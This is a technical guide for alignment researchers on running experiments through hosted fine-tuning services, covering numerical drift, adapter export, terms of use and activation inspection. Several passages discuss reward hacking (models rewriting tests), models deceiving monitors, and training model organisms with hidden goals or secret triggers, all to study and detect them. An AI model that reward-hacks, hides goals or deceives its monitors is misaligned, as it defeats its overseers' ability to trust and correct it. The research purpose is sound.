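Score centring subtracts the drift, using the sampler's probabilities for the most likely tokens at each position. It worked well against low precision but poorly against stale weights, so a correction that stabilises a synchronous run may fail in an asynchronous one. The PPO figures may not carry over to Tinker, because the version of PPO tested measured its probability ratio from the trainer's weights before each batch. PPO still worked with stale weights in Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, which Li and colleagues attribute to a different reference point for the ratio.

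Low precision doesn't always harm training. Marek and Ryabinin found that with mild compression of the sampler's weights, uncorrected training ran stably for 800 steps and performed as well as the corrected versions. As compression increased, the corrected versions outperformed uncorrected training.

A few steps of staleness can also be harmless. Nous Research, an AI company, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school maths problems through Tinker, accepting rollouts up to three steps old. Rewards roughly matched those of Tinker's own synchronous script and reached 0.9 in two minutes instead of three. The task was easy, though, and the run lasted only 50 steps.

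The providers largely let customers decide how much staleness to allow. Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters*, a guide from 2025, recommends setting the limit below five steps and discarding older rollouts. Fireworks AI's *Cookbook* sets the limit to zero by default. Together AI offers an asynchronous mode that runs one step behind, but advises customers to start with the synchronous mode.

Discarding old rollouts can distort an experiment, because long episodes are more likely to pass the age limit. If a coding agent can cheat a test in two minutes but needs twenty to solve the problem honestly, the discarded episodes will mostly be honest. The model then trains on a higher proportion of cheating episodes than it produced. A researcher who studies reward hacking should log the length and reward of every discarded rollout, or train synchronously.

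### What the providers do about it

The most direct remedy is to make the trainer and the sampler compute the same thing. Fireworks AI says it matches their number formats and kernels, and uses batch-invariant kernels for some large MoE models. Together AI says its trainer matches the precision of the sampler's output.

Both companies also replay expert selections on supported MoE models. The sampler records which experts each token used in each layer, and the trainer uses those experts instead of selecting its own. This removes the large errors that occur when the trainer and sampler use different experts, but small rounding differences remain.

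Importance correction adjusts the update to account for the mismatch rather than removing it. The exact ratio is unbiased but can be unstable. On one trained MoE model, Yu and colleagues calculated that exact correction raised their bound on the gradient's error to more than twenty times the uncorrected value, because of a few enormous ratios. Practical methods therefore limit the ratio. Truncated importance sampling caps it, and IcePop ignores tokens whose ratio falls outside a set range. Yu and colleagues propose a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so the cap is tighter for more probable tokens. They report that it had the best average score on all three MoE models they tested. These methods need only the two logprobs, so a hosted user can write them as custom losses.

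Together AI says all its RL losses correct for older samples. Fireworks AI's asynchronous script applies truncated importance sampling by default, but a setting that reuses the sampler's logprobs makes the correction ratio equal to 1. In the VeXact experiments, combining a cap on token ratios with rejection of whole answers that had a large accumulated mismatch came close to the exact-match result.

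Thinking Machines says its StableReinforce loss kept runs stable in its own tests, under both numerical differences and asynchronous training, but its announcement gives no figures. Baseten has a built-in score-centring loss, for which the sampler records the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens by default. *s$^3$* (2026), which trains groups of cooperating models, combines IcePop with score centring and accepts rollouts up to four updates old.

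A researcher who samples elsewhere can undo this work. Sail Research's *RL fine-tuning with Tinker* explains how to train on Tinker while generating every rollout on Sail's servers. This setup introduces a second company's kernels and precision. By contrast, retrain's *Tinker Forecasting Note* concludes from Mantic's project that using Tinker for both training and sampling reduces the mismatch between them.

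### How to check a hosted run

A hosted user can verify the result of all this alignment work, even without seeing how the provider did it. The sampler returns log q with each rollout, and `forward_backward` returns log p for the same tokens. On Tinker the comparison adds no charge, since the script already has both numbers:

```python
out = client.forward_backward(batch, "importance_sampling").result()
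gaps = []
for item, res, mask in zip(batch, out.loss_fn_outputs, answer_masks):
    q = item.loss_fn_inputs["logprobs"].to_torch()   # sampler
    p = res["logprobs"].to_torch()                   # trainer
    gaps.append((p - q)[mask])                       # answer tokens only
gap = torch.cat(gaps)
kl_v1 = -gap.mean()
kl_v2 = 0.5 * (gap ** 2).mean()
clipped = ((gap.exp() < 0.8) | (gap.exp() > 1.2)).float().mean()
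```

The mask matters because scripts usually fill the prompt positions with zeros. The trainer computes log p before the update, so if the sampler had the latest weights, the whole gap comes from numerical differences. An illustration on Together AI's site lists seven tokens with gaps of −0.001, −0.003, 0, 0.002, −0.001, −0.003 and 0.001, which give a `kl_v1` of 0.0007 and a `kl_v2` of 0.000002. Large errors can cancel out in `kl_v1`, so it is worth logging both metrics and the largest gap.

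In Thinking Machines' experience, training is stable when this KL stays below 0.01. That limit is loose, since a `kl_v2` of 0.01 corresponds to a typical logprob gap of 0.14, or a probability ratio of about 1.15, on every token. The importance-weighted run in the company's 2025 experiment stayed around 0.001. If the value is high from the first step, the researcher should first look for an error in the script, such as logprobs shifted by one position or retokenized text. Sampling cut-offs can also raise it, since they change the probabilities the sampler draws from.

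A low KL doesn't prove that a run is healthy. In the VeXact experiments with recomputed logprobs, the KL between the old and new trainer stayed flat for 700 steps while the reward was falling. The code above avoids this problem by using the sampler's own logprobs. The KL it measures is also different from the KL penalty against a reference model, which Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402* recommends to discourage reward hacking.

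For asynchronous runs, a low effective sample size is a useful warning that importance sampling may fail. For n importance ratios r, it is (Σr)² / (nΣr²), which equals 1 when all the ratios are the same. Li and colleagues found that importance sampling with a stale sampler began to fail on Qwen3-1.7B at step 11, when this value dropped below one half. They responded by copying fresh weights to the sampler at that point, which a hosted user's script can also do.

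| Diagnostic | Where it can run | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average and largest logprob gap | Hosted | Both logprobs |
| Share of tokens outside the clipping range | Hosted | Both logprobs |
| Total gap for each answer | Hosted | Both logprobs |
| Effective sample size | Hosted | Both logprobs |
| Age of each rollout | Hosted | The script's record of weight versions |
| Separating lag from numerical error | Hosted, for a fee | A forward pass with the old checkpoint |
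| Whether both programs used the same experts | Own machines | Expert choices from both programs |
| Batch size and kernel for each request | Own machines | Server logs |
| A comparison run with no mismatch | Own machines | Control of both programs |

Separating lag from numerical error on every rollout would double the $91 training charge in the GPT-OSS-120B example with 1,000-token answers. Checking every tenth batch would add about $9.

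### Evidence for claims about reward hacking and deception

An alignment experiment often depends on the claim that a particular reward caused a particular behaviour. The numerical mismatch could also explain the behaviour, but how plausible that is depends on the claim. The measured failures mostly lowered the reward, so numerical error is an unlikely cause if the reward rises while transcripts show the model rewriting its tests.

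Negative results are more vulnerable. A researcher may report that a model did not learn to exploit a flawed reward, or that it stopped deceiving a monitor, when the updates were not reaching the sampler. Comparisons between conditions are also at risk. If one reward leads to 4,000-token answers and another to 1,000-token answers, a consistent gap of 0.002 per token produces a whole-answer ratio of about 3,000 for the longer answers and 7.4 for the shorter ones. A difference in deception between the two conditions could then be due to answer length.

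The most useful control is to repeat the run with several seeds and a different correction, such as StableReinforce instead of plain importance sampling. It also helps to plot the behaviour and the logprob gap against training steps. If the exploit is already common at a checkpoint where the gap is still small, and it reappears under both corrections, the reward is the better explanation. Training on random rewards as a control would not reveal drift, because the expected advantage would be zero at every point in an answer.

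A claim that rests on a small difference may justify one exact-match run on rented GPUs. The GRPO experiments with VeXact used eight H100s for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which would cost about $22 an hour at the October 2026 transaction price. The 30-billion-parameter MoE experiment used 64 H100s, which would cost about $175 an hour.

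## Can the researcher take the trained model away, and under what rules?

Customers of all three main services can download what they train, at least as an adapter. They generally can't download the optimiser's state, and some adapters need conversion before other software can load them. The rules are less clear on whether a researcher may train a harmful model. Thinking Machines' terms forbid deceptive and harmful uses of Tinker, with no exception for research on model organisms.

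### What each service lets the customer download

Tinker has three kinds of checkpoint, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints*. `save_state` makes training checkpoints for resuming a run, `save_weights_for_sampler` stores only the adapter, for generating text on Tinker, and `save_weights_external` exports the weights for use elsewhere.

The sample listing in Thinking Machines Lab's *tinker checkpoint* includes a 102-megabyte sampler checkpoint and a 306-megabyte training checkpoint. The threefold difference is consistent with the training checkpoint also storing the two running averages that Adam keeps for every trainable parameter. The download command accepts a training checkpoint, but Tinker first converts it into a temporary external checkpoint. That conversion starts a training session on the base model, so it may fail once Tinker has retired the model. It is safer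 to export important checkpoints while the project is running.

A run that moves to other hardware therefore needs a fresh optimiser. With a decay constant of 0.95, Adam's averages cover roughly the last 20 steps and recover quickly. With 0.999, they cover roughly 1,000 steps, and the first updates after the move may differ noticeably from those of an uninterrupted run.

To get a copy of a model trained on Fireworks AI, the researcher promotes a sampler checkpoint to a named model and downloads it with *firectl model download*. The sampler checkpoint contains the adapter in a LoRA run and the whole model in a full-parameter run, about 16 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters. Full-parameter runs can also save only the difference from an earlier checkpoint, at about a tenth of the size, but the customer can't promote those files. Fireworks AI saves the optimiser's state in separate checkpoints,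 which can resume a run but can't become deployable models. The command's reference page doesn't list which models qualify for download, so a group planning a long full-parameter run should test the command on a short one first.

For managed jobs, Together AI lets the customer download either the adapter or a merged model, with the adapter already added to the base weights. The customer can also download the checkpoint from a particular step, which helps in studying when a trait first appears.

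| Service | Adapter | Merged model | Full-parameter weights | Optimiser state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker | Yes | The researcher merges it | Not trained | Stays on Tinker |
| Fireworks AI, Training API | Yes | The researcher merges it | Deployable; test the download | Stays on the service |
| Together AI, managed jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not among the download types |

Researchers also need to save their training logs. By late November 2026, Fireworks AI had stopped accepting new managed SFT and DPO jobs and was directing customers to its Training API. Models from old jobs can still be deployed, but the company keeps their step-by-step loss records for only seven days.

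### From a Tinker checkpoint to a model that runs elsewhere

For a rank-32 adapter on Qwen3-8B, the route has four steps:

1. The script calls `save_weights_external("final")`, which returns an address on Tinker.
2. The command `tinker checkpoint download`, followed by that address, copies the files into a new directory. A script can instead request a temporary link for each file.
3. A conversion function renames the matrices to match the layer names in the Hugging Face version of the model. It writes them in the format of PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters. This step doesn't need the base model's weights.
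4. The researcher loads the base model and attaches the adapter.

The last two steps take a few lines of Python:

```python
weights.build_lora_adapter(
    base_model="Qwen/Qwen3-8B",
    adapter_path=adapter_dir,
    output_path="peft_adapter",
)
base = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("Qwen/Qwen3-8B")
model = PeftModel.from_pretrained(base, "peft_adapter")
```

The open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang can load the same files and switch between several adapters on one copy of the base model. Tinker can also upload an adapter directly to Hugging Face, where it is private by default.

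The converted adapter comes with a small configuration file. In the example in Thinking Machines Lab's *Convert to PEFT LoRA Adapter*, the file lists a rank of 16 and an α of 32, so the model multiplies BA by 2 before adding it. Tinker has no setting for α, so this file is where a researcher can find the value to report in a methods section.

Merging produces a single ordinary model instead. The function in Thinking Machines Lab's *Merge into a HuggingFace Model* downloads the base model and computes W + (α/r)BA for each matrix. It processes one file at a time, so it needs memory for about one file rather than the whole model.

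Merging an adapter into its base model can weaken the effect of fine-tuning through rounding. Many base models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can only represent numbers near 0.02 in steps of about 0.00012. If the merged model keeps that format, a change of less than 0.00006 to such a weight is rounded away. An unmerged adapter avoids this because the software computes its contribution separately. A researcher studying a subtle trait should keep the adapter as the master copy and check that the merged model still shows the trait.

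Both tutorials pass a sampler checkpoint to the download function, as the older *Downloading Weights* guide did in December 2025, but the current command rejects sampler checkpoints. If a copied example fails, exporting the weights again with `save_weights_external` fixes the problem.

### The size of an adapter

For a weight matrix with n rows and m columns, LoRA trains r(n + m) numbers. Each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers has seven such matrices:

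| Matrices | Dimensions | n + m, all matrices in the row |
|---|---|---|
| Attention query and output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Attention key and value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 10,240 |
| Three MLP matrices | 12,288 × 4,096 or the reverse | 49,152 |
| Total per layer | | 75,776 |

At rank 32, the layers need 75,776 × 32 × 36 = 87.3 million parameters. Adapting the final layer, which has a row for each of 151,936 tokens, adds another 5.0 million. The total of 92.3 million comes to 185 megabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 369 at four.

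Tinker's exported adapters appear to use four bytes per parameter. Thinking Machines Lab's example adapter, for Qwen3.5-4B at rank 16, takes up 145.89 megabytes. An adapter of that rank for that model has a calculated total of about 36.5 million parameters, which would take up 146 megabytes at four bytes each.

The base model has 8.2 billion parameters and takes up 16.4 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, about 44 times as much as the larger version of the adapter. In *hereditary weights*, Conmy published 77 sets of trained weights from one research project. The adapters among them, including exports from Tinker, came without their base models, so anyone who wants to use one has to load the right base model first. Qwen3-8B is a short download, but Kimi-K3.1-Pro needs a whole cluster.

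### Where conversion can fail

Converting an MoE model's adapter to the standard format can make it much larger. On Tinker, all the experts in a layer share some of the adapter's matrices, while the standard format needs a separate copy for each expert. The Hugging Face user hemlang reports in *Inkling-Small-Hemlock-SFT-LoRA* that conversion tripled the size of an Inkling-Small adapter with no benefit, so hemlang published the unconverted files for use with a serving program that reads Tinker's own format.

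Other software may not accept an adapter on every type of layer. In October 2025, Fireworks AI accepted uploaded adapters if they changed only the standard attention and MLP matrices or the part of an MoE layer that selects experts. Thinking Machines Lab's example adapter changes thirteen types of matrix, including six that Fireworks did not accept, such as the token embeddings and the matrices of a newer kind of attention. A Qwen3-8B adapter would meet this restriction if the researcher left the final layer untrained. For other models, merging the adapter into the base model avoids the problem.

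Fireworks AI also required uploaded adapters to have a rank between 4 and 64. The rank-1 adapters that Turner, Soligo and colleagues used to study emergent misalignment fall below that range, although a researcher could pad the matrices with zeros to reach rank 4. The company ignored every configuration field except the rank and the list of matrices. Taken literally, that includes α, so an uploaded adapter might run at the wrong strength.

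A short test catches most of these faults. Before leaving Tinker, the researcher records the trained model's logprobs for a few hundred answer tokens, and later computes them again with the exported model. Small, scattered differences come from rounding. If the exported model's logprobs match those of the untrained base model, the software running it has not applied the adapter. Large differences across all the tokens suggest a missing layer or a wrong scale.

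### Starting from somebody else's weights

Many alignment experiments have several stages. A group might train a model to hide a goal, apply safety training, and then test whether the goal is still there. If one service runs every stage, the researcher can load the checkpoint from the previous stage. On Fireworks AI, for example, a training script can start from another job's checkpoint, with the step count reset to zero. Starting from a model organism that another group made on its own GPUs is harder.

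Thinking Machines' terms refer to customers' own models, but as of mid-November 2026 Tinker has no documented way to upload a checkpoint, and its checkpoint commands do not include one. Groups that both use Tinker can share a checkpoint by publishing it, which lets other users load it from its address. The owner can withdraw it later. This may be too open for a dangerous model organism, because the publish command has no option to limit access to specific people.

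The most direct way to continue training from another group's adapter is through Together AI, which lets customers fine-tune Hugging Face models outside its catalogue. A researcher can merge the adapter into its base model, upload the result to Hugging Face, and use it as the base model for a managed SFT or DPO job. The other option is to upload a base model to Fireworks AI.

Merging between stages changes the experiment slightly. If the second stage continues the same adapter, safety training can directly overwrite the matrices that hold the hidden goal. If the first adapter has become part of the base model, the new weights are

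W + (α/r)B₁A₁ + (α/r)B₂A₂

where only B₂ and A₂ can change. Safety training then has to counteract the goal rather than erase it. A comparison of two safety methods should therefore use the same arrangement for both.

### Inkling 2 Small and closed weights

A model on a training service is not always open-weight. On 5 November 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small on Tinker for sampling and fine-tuning, but kept its weights closed. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), customers could download their checkpoints only once the base weights were released. The company planned to release the base weights the following week under the Apache 2.0 licence, after outside organisations had finished testing the model's safety. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) classed the model as proprietary at launch. Thinking Machines had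 released the weights by 21 November.

The delay in releasing the weights was deliberate. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* presents hosted fine-tuning as a stage between API access and full release. The provider can monitor customers, maintain safeguards and revoke access during this stage, but not after people have downloaded the weights. Researchers who began work on 5 November could train the model with their own loss functions, but could not export it or examine its activations. If the safety tests had gone badly, their adapters might have stayed on Tinker indefinitely. Researchers whose project depends on taking the model away should check that the base weights are already public.

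### Training a harmful model on purpose

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), last updated on 10 January, forbid any use of Tinker that is fraudulent, false or deceptive, or that promotes hatred, violence or harm. They also forbid anything that "otherwise may be harmful or objectionable", which the company judges at its sole discretion. They don't mention safety research or model organisms. A researcher who trains a model to lie in order to test a lie detector deceives nobody, so the ban on deceptive use arguably doesn't apply, but the ban on "harmful or objectionable" use could apply to almost any model organism.

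In practice, Thinking Machines encourages this kind of research. It funds safety research, and it trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests as part of its own safety testing. But under its grant terms, recipients must still follow Tinker's ordinary terms of service. It is worth getting written permission in advance for an experiment that might alarm a reviewer who saw only the training data.

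Three narrower rules could also affect alignment work:

- Customers may not transmit malicious code. Code with accidental-looking security flaws, which researchers have used to produce emergent misalignment, is probably acceptable, but working malware is not.
- Customers may not upload legally protected data, such as health or financial information. Invented examples of bad medical advice contain no patient's records, but real consultations would break the rule.
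- Customers may not use Tinker for "benchmarking or competitive analysis of the Service". A published comparison of trainer-sampler mismatch on Tinker and Fireworks AI might need permission.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose the model. Thinking Machines can suspend an account immediately. When a contract ends, the company promises reasonable efforts to keep the customer's files available for 30 days, unless it ended the contract because the customer broke the terms. Its liability is limited to $100 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. A group working on deliberately harmful models should download each checkpoint it wants to keep.

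### Licences that follow the weights

The base model's licence continues to apply after training. Thinking Machines' terms make customers responsible for complying with the licences of other companies' models, which vary. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B use Apache 2.0, which allows modification and redistribution with few conditions. Llama 3.1's licence requires anyone who distributes a fine-tuned version to begin its name with "Llama". Anyone who publishes a merged model has to meet the licence's conditions, because the model contains the base weights. It is less certain whether those conditions cover an adapter, which doesn't contain them. Including the base model's licence with either avoids most difficulties.

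Inkling is also subject to Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), dated 15 July. The policy covers the company's weights and any modified version, on Tinker or elsewhere, and overrides the Tinker terms where they conflict. It forbids creating malicious code, producing content designed to deceive or defraud people, and removing safeguards to generate prohibited content. The section on sexually explicit content has an exception for scientific purposes, but the policy has no general exception for safety research. Apache 2.0 contains no such restrictions, so it is unclear how far the policy binds somebody who downloads Inkling 2 Small under that licence.

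### Ownership, screening and privacy

Thinking Machines claims no ownership of customers' data or outputs, or of the changes customers make to its own models. It promises not to train on customer content or share it with others for that purpose. Grant recipients get less protection because they give the company a licence over their results.

The Tinker terms allow the company to remove any content it chooses and to review data and outputs, by software or by hand, to check that customers follow the rules. They do not require any screening or specify how often it happens. Researchers should assume that an employee may read a dataset of harmful examples.

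According to a machine-written summary on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, Fireworks AI's terms of 10 July 2026 let the company close accounts without notice or cause, give it a licence over users' inputs and outputs, and restrict the use of outputs to train other models. If the summary is right, the last restriction could affect a group that wants to distil a model hosted there into one of its own. No person has checked the summary, so the original text is worth reading carefully before a project starts.

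Restrictions on where data can be held can also be an obstacle. As of September 2026, Fireworks AI let enterprise customers confine their data to the United States, but blocked all training jobs while that setting was on. Together AI offers data residency to enterprise customers and has a zero-retention policy that customers must enable. A fine-tuning service has to hold the dataset for at least as long as the job runs, so anyone with confidential data should ask whether that policy covers training files. Researchers can also ask either company whether it permits deliberately deceptive models.

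## Can the researcher see inside the trained model?

The researcher cannot see inside the model through the training service. As of late November 2026, Tinker returns tokens, logprobs and a few statistics, and its documentation describes no way to read or change activations. But anyone who can download the adapter can attach it to the base model on a rented GPU and read every value inside the model. This costs a few dollars for an 8-billion-parameter model. For the largest models, an hour of inspection can cost more than a small training run.

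### What the services return

Thinking Machines' *SamplingClient*, the reference for version 0.39.0 of the Tinker software, lists what a researcher can request from the sampler:

- generated tokens, with the logprob of each
- the logprob of every token in the prompt
- the most likely tokens at each position, with their logprobs
- the logprobs of any tokens the researcher names, at chosen positions in the prompt
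- alternative tokens for each prompt position, drawn at random from the model's own predictions

A training step returns the loss function's outputs for each example, such as logprobs, and some metrics for the whole batch. For MoE models, Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.ForwardBackwardOutput* adds five metrics on how evenly the tokens spread across the experts. If the busiest expert in a typical layer gets three times an even share of the tokens, the metric `e_max_violation:mean` is 2. These metrics describe the model's internals only in aggregate, so they don't show which expert handled a particular token.

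The list has no field for gradients, and Tinker's reference describes no data type for activations or for attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on earlier ones. Researchers also can't attach a hook, a piece of code that runs at a chosen layer and can read or change the values there.

June 2026 documentation from two competitors, Fireworks AI and Baseten, describes similar output. Custom losses on Fireworks AI work only through logprobs, and Baseten's *Sampling client* offers logprobs for the prompt and for the most likely alternative tokens. Together AI's training-loop API has largely the same calls as Tinker, so it probably has the same limits, but a researcher who needs activations would have to ask the company.

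Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third Party Research* (2023) lists the kinds of access that outside researchers need. It treats fine-tuning (including with RL or a custom loss), inspecting activations, and modifying activations as separate kinds. Of these three, training-loop APIs provide only fine-tuning.

### Methods that need activations

Most of the methods below use the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. In Qwen3-8B this vector, h, has 4,096 entries after each of the 36 layers.

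**Linear probes** classify a model's activation vector h with a single weighted sum. The researcher collects h from honest and deceptive answers, for example, then fits a vector w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for deceptive answers and close to 0 for honest ones. Fitting takes seconds on a laptop, but a researcher using a hosted service can't collect the data because the service doesn't return h.

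**Activation steering** adds cv to the activation h while the model generates text, where v is a steering vector and c sets the strength. The researcher often computes v as the average h on text that shows a trait minus the average h on text that doesn't. Steering needs a hook that can change h as well as read it.

**Activation patching** is a way to find where a model uses a piece of information. Suppose one prompt tells the model that it is being tested and another says that it isn't. The honest answer has a logprob of −1 after the first prompt and −3 after the second. The researcher copies the activation h at one layer and token from the first run into the second. If the logprob rises to −1.5, the patch has restored 75% of the difference. Testing 36 layers at 50 token positions takes 1,800 patched runs.

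**Sparse autoencoders** break h into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once and many of which correspond to concepts people recognise. The usual form computes

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂

and minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where the second term keeps most entries of f at zero. The method needs activations from a huge amount of text. For the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting them from one layer for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. The company then used the resulting features to steer the model in the middle of its chain of thought.

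**Comparing a model before and after training** involves running both versions on the same text and subtracting one version's activations (h) from the other's. If the average difference points in the same direction on unrelated prompts, training may have installed a general trait. Part of this comparison can be done from a downloaded adapter without running the model. Each adapted matrix adds (α/r)B(Ax) to its layer's output for an input x, so the columns of B span every direction in which training could push that output. A laptop can compare those directions across two adapters. Finding which prompts trigger the push still requires activations.

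### Training remotely and inspecting locally

The researcher trains on the service, downloads and converts the adapter, and attaches it to the base model on a GPU with hooks. This code records one layer's activations for a single prompt, with the adapter on and then off:

```python
saved = []
def keep(module, inputs, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    saved.append(h.detach().float().cpu())

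layer = model.get_base_model().model.layers[20]
hook = layer.register_forward_hook(keep)
with torch.no_grad():
    model(**prompt)                  # trained model
    with model.disable_adapter():
        model(**prompt)              # base model
hook.remove()
change = saved[0] - saved[1]
```

With LoRA, a researcher can compare the model before and after training using one copy of the base weights and the adapter. If the researcher merges the adapter into those weights or trains all the parameters, the comparison requires a second complete model.

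A researcher can collect activations from rollouts saved during a hosted RL run by passing the text back through the model, provided the script kept the exact tokens and a checkpoint from that point in training. This is much faster than generating the text again, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Goodfire collected its activations this way. The recomputed activations won't exactly match those in the provider's sampler, for the same reasons that the trainer's and sampler's results differ.

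PyTorch hooks are flexible but slow with standard software. *vLLM-Lens* (2026), a plugin from the UK government, adds probes and steering to vLLM, which is much faster. Its developers generated 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-parameter model while recording one layer. The plugin was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's Transformers library and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, a popular interpretability package. They had tuned the plugin on the cluster they used for the test, which may have inflated its speed advantage. The plugin also works only on the residual stream, so studying attention patterns requires one of the slower tools or extra code.

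A researcher may also have to inspect a model locally because, according to Together AI's *Supported models*, the company can fine-tune some models that it can't host on a dedicated endpoint.

### Memory and cost

The memory needed to run a model is

number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

At two bytes per parameter, Llama-3.1-70B's weights take up 140 gigabytes. AWS's *NxD Inference Features Configuration Guide* gives a total of about 148 gigabytes for one sequence at a time, so working memory adds roughly 6%.

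Larger batches need more GPU memory, mostly for the key-value cache, which stores two vectors per layer for every token processed. In Qwen3-8B each vector has 1,024 entries, so a token takes 2 × 1,024 × 36 × 2 bytes, or 147 kilobytes, and 32 conversations of 2,000 tokens take 9.4 gigabytes. Saving h for those conversations takes another 0.5 gigabytes for one layer and 18.9 for all 36, which is more than the weights take. A hook should therefore keep only the layers and tokens the study needs, or move the vectors to CPU memory as it runs.

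The next table allows 20% for working memory and uses 80-gigabyte H100s at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour. The last two columns show how many hours of inspection the cost of a training run on Tinker would buy. The two runs are the 1.64-million-token supervised run and the 100-step RL run with 1,000-token answers from the cost comparison above. On the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6, they would cost $7.94 and $1,202 at the rates Thinking Machines Lab listed in November 2026.

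| Model | Weights | With working memory | GPUs | Rent per hour | Hours of rent equal to the supervised run | Hours of rent equal to the RL run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16 GB | 20 GB | 1 | $2.74 | 0.3 | 44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54 GB | 65 GB | 1 | $2.74 | 2.5 | 398 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 234 GB | 281 GB | 4 | $10.96 | 0.1 | 17 |
| Kimi-K2.6, two bytes | 2,000 GB | 2,400 GB | 32 | $87.68 | 0.1 | 14 |
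| Kimi-K2.6, four bits | 500 GB | 600 GB | 8 | $21.92 | 0.4 | 55 |

Inspection starts to take up most of the budget when a model no longer fits on one GPU, which in this table happens between 27 and 117 billion parameters. MoE models widen the gap between inspection and training costs, because their low training prices reflect only active parameters, while the GPUs used for inspection have to hold every expert. GPT-OSS-120B therefore needs four times as many GPUs to inspect as Qwen3.8-27B, although it is cheaper to train. For the small supervised run, an hour of inspection costs nine times as much as training for GPT-OSS-120B and eleven times as much for Kimi-K2.6. With RL, training remains the larger expense unless inspection takes about two working days.

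For small models, the rental cost hardly matters. An hour with Qwen3-8B costs $2.74, compared with 72 cents for the supervised run, and a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can do the same work with small batches.

Once a large model is running, simple measurements are quick. *vLLM-Lens* tested three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations in just under two minutes with GPT-OSS-120B on four H100s, and in four and a half minutes with Kimi-K2.5 on sixteen. The Kimi test used about $3 of GPU time at the transaction price, so most of a researcher's bill would come from loading the model and fixing mistakes while the GPUs sit idle. The sixteen GPUs have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, too little to hold Kimi's trillion parameters at two bytes each, so the test must have used compressed weights. Compression changes the activations slightly, so a researcher who fits a probe on a compressed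 model should also test it on one.

Sparse autoencoders cost much more. Goodfire processed 14,000 tokens a second on each eight-GPU machine and used ten machines for six hours, or 480 GPU-hours. At the H100 transaction price, that is about $1,300, excluding storage and training the autoencoder. Reusing an autoencoder trained on the base model avoids this expense, but it may lack features for whatever the fine-tuning added.

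### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Some remote services are built specifically for inspecting models. The largest public one is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University runs with a $9 million award from the US National Science Foundation, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NDIF keeps open-weight models loaded on shared GPUs and lets researchers run their own code inside the forward pass for free.

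Researchers write that code with NNsight, an open-source Python library:

```python
model = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-70B")
with model.trace("The capital of France is", remote=True):
    h = model.model.layers[40].output.save()
```

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) explains that the library turns the lines inside the `with` block into an intervention graph, which specifies which values to read or change and where in the model. The library sends this graph to NDIF instead of running the lines on the researcher's machine. NDIF carries out the operations during an ordinary forward pass and returns the values marked with `save`. Many users can share one copy of the model because each request changes only its own activations, not the weights. A researcher can develop a method on a small local model, then set `remote=True` to run it on a large one.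 NNsight can also return gradients, which Tinker does not.

The choice of models is narrow. In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm", which presumably means that NDIF loads them on request. NDIF had one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, according to ACCESS's *Delta GPU*, so the H200 machine has 1,128 gigabytes. That is enough for Llama 405B at two bytes per parameter (810 gigabytes) or DeepSeek R1 at one byte (671 gigabytes), but not both at once. A trillion-parameter model would fit only if compressed.

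NDIF hosts almost none of the models that researchers can now train on Tinker, which retired its last Llama models on 12 June 2026. The one clear match is GPT-OSS-20B, which NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* listed in April 2026. At two bytes per parameter, this model takes up 42 gigabytes and fits on one rented GPU, so using NDIF would save the researcher only a few dollars an hour.

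NDIF's pages also don't describe a way to upload a LoRA adapter, but there are two possible routes. The first is to write the adapter as an intervention. *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, an older post on PyTorch's developer forum, mentions this use. The researcher's code would add (α/r)B(Ax) to the output of every adapted matrix. For a full Qwen3-8B adapter, that means 252 additions and at least 185 megabytes of weights to send. The second route is to merge the adapter into the base model and publish the whole model. NDIF offers to deploy models on demand, "including checkpoints", but a group should ask whether that covers its own model before planning a study around it.

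Another limit is that NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts the shared GPUs to education and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, although anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware. Eligible researchers may also be able to get time on Delta, the supercomputer NDIF uses, and run a fine-tuned model there themselves. In June 2026, jobs for its H200 machines waited 4.8 hours on average and 74 hours at worst.

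### Activations after training and during it

Downloading the adapter is enough for studies that need activations only after training. For example, a researcher can train a model organism on Tinker, then test whether a probe detects the model's dishonesty or patch activations to find where the model uses a secret trigger.

It also works for studies of how a trait develops. A script can export the adapter every 50 steps, which gives twenty snapshots of a 1,000-step run, and the researcher can inspect them later in one session. The snapshots may miss a change that appears and disappears between exports, but the researcher can resume from an earlier training checkpoint and save more often. The rerun will differ slightly from the original because of the numerical differences described above.

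The researcher can also use activations to make occasional decisions during a run. If a probe on the latest snapshot shows that deception is rising, they can stop the run or change the data. Tinker doesn't charge for waiting, so they can pause the run while they take the measurement on a rented GPU.

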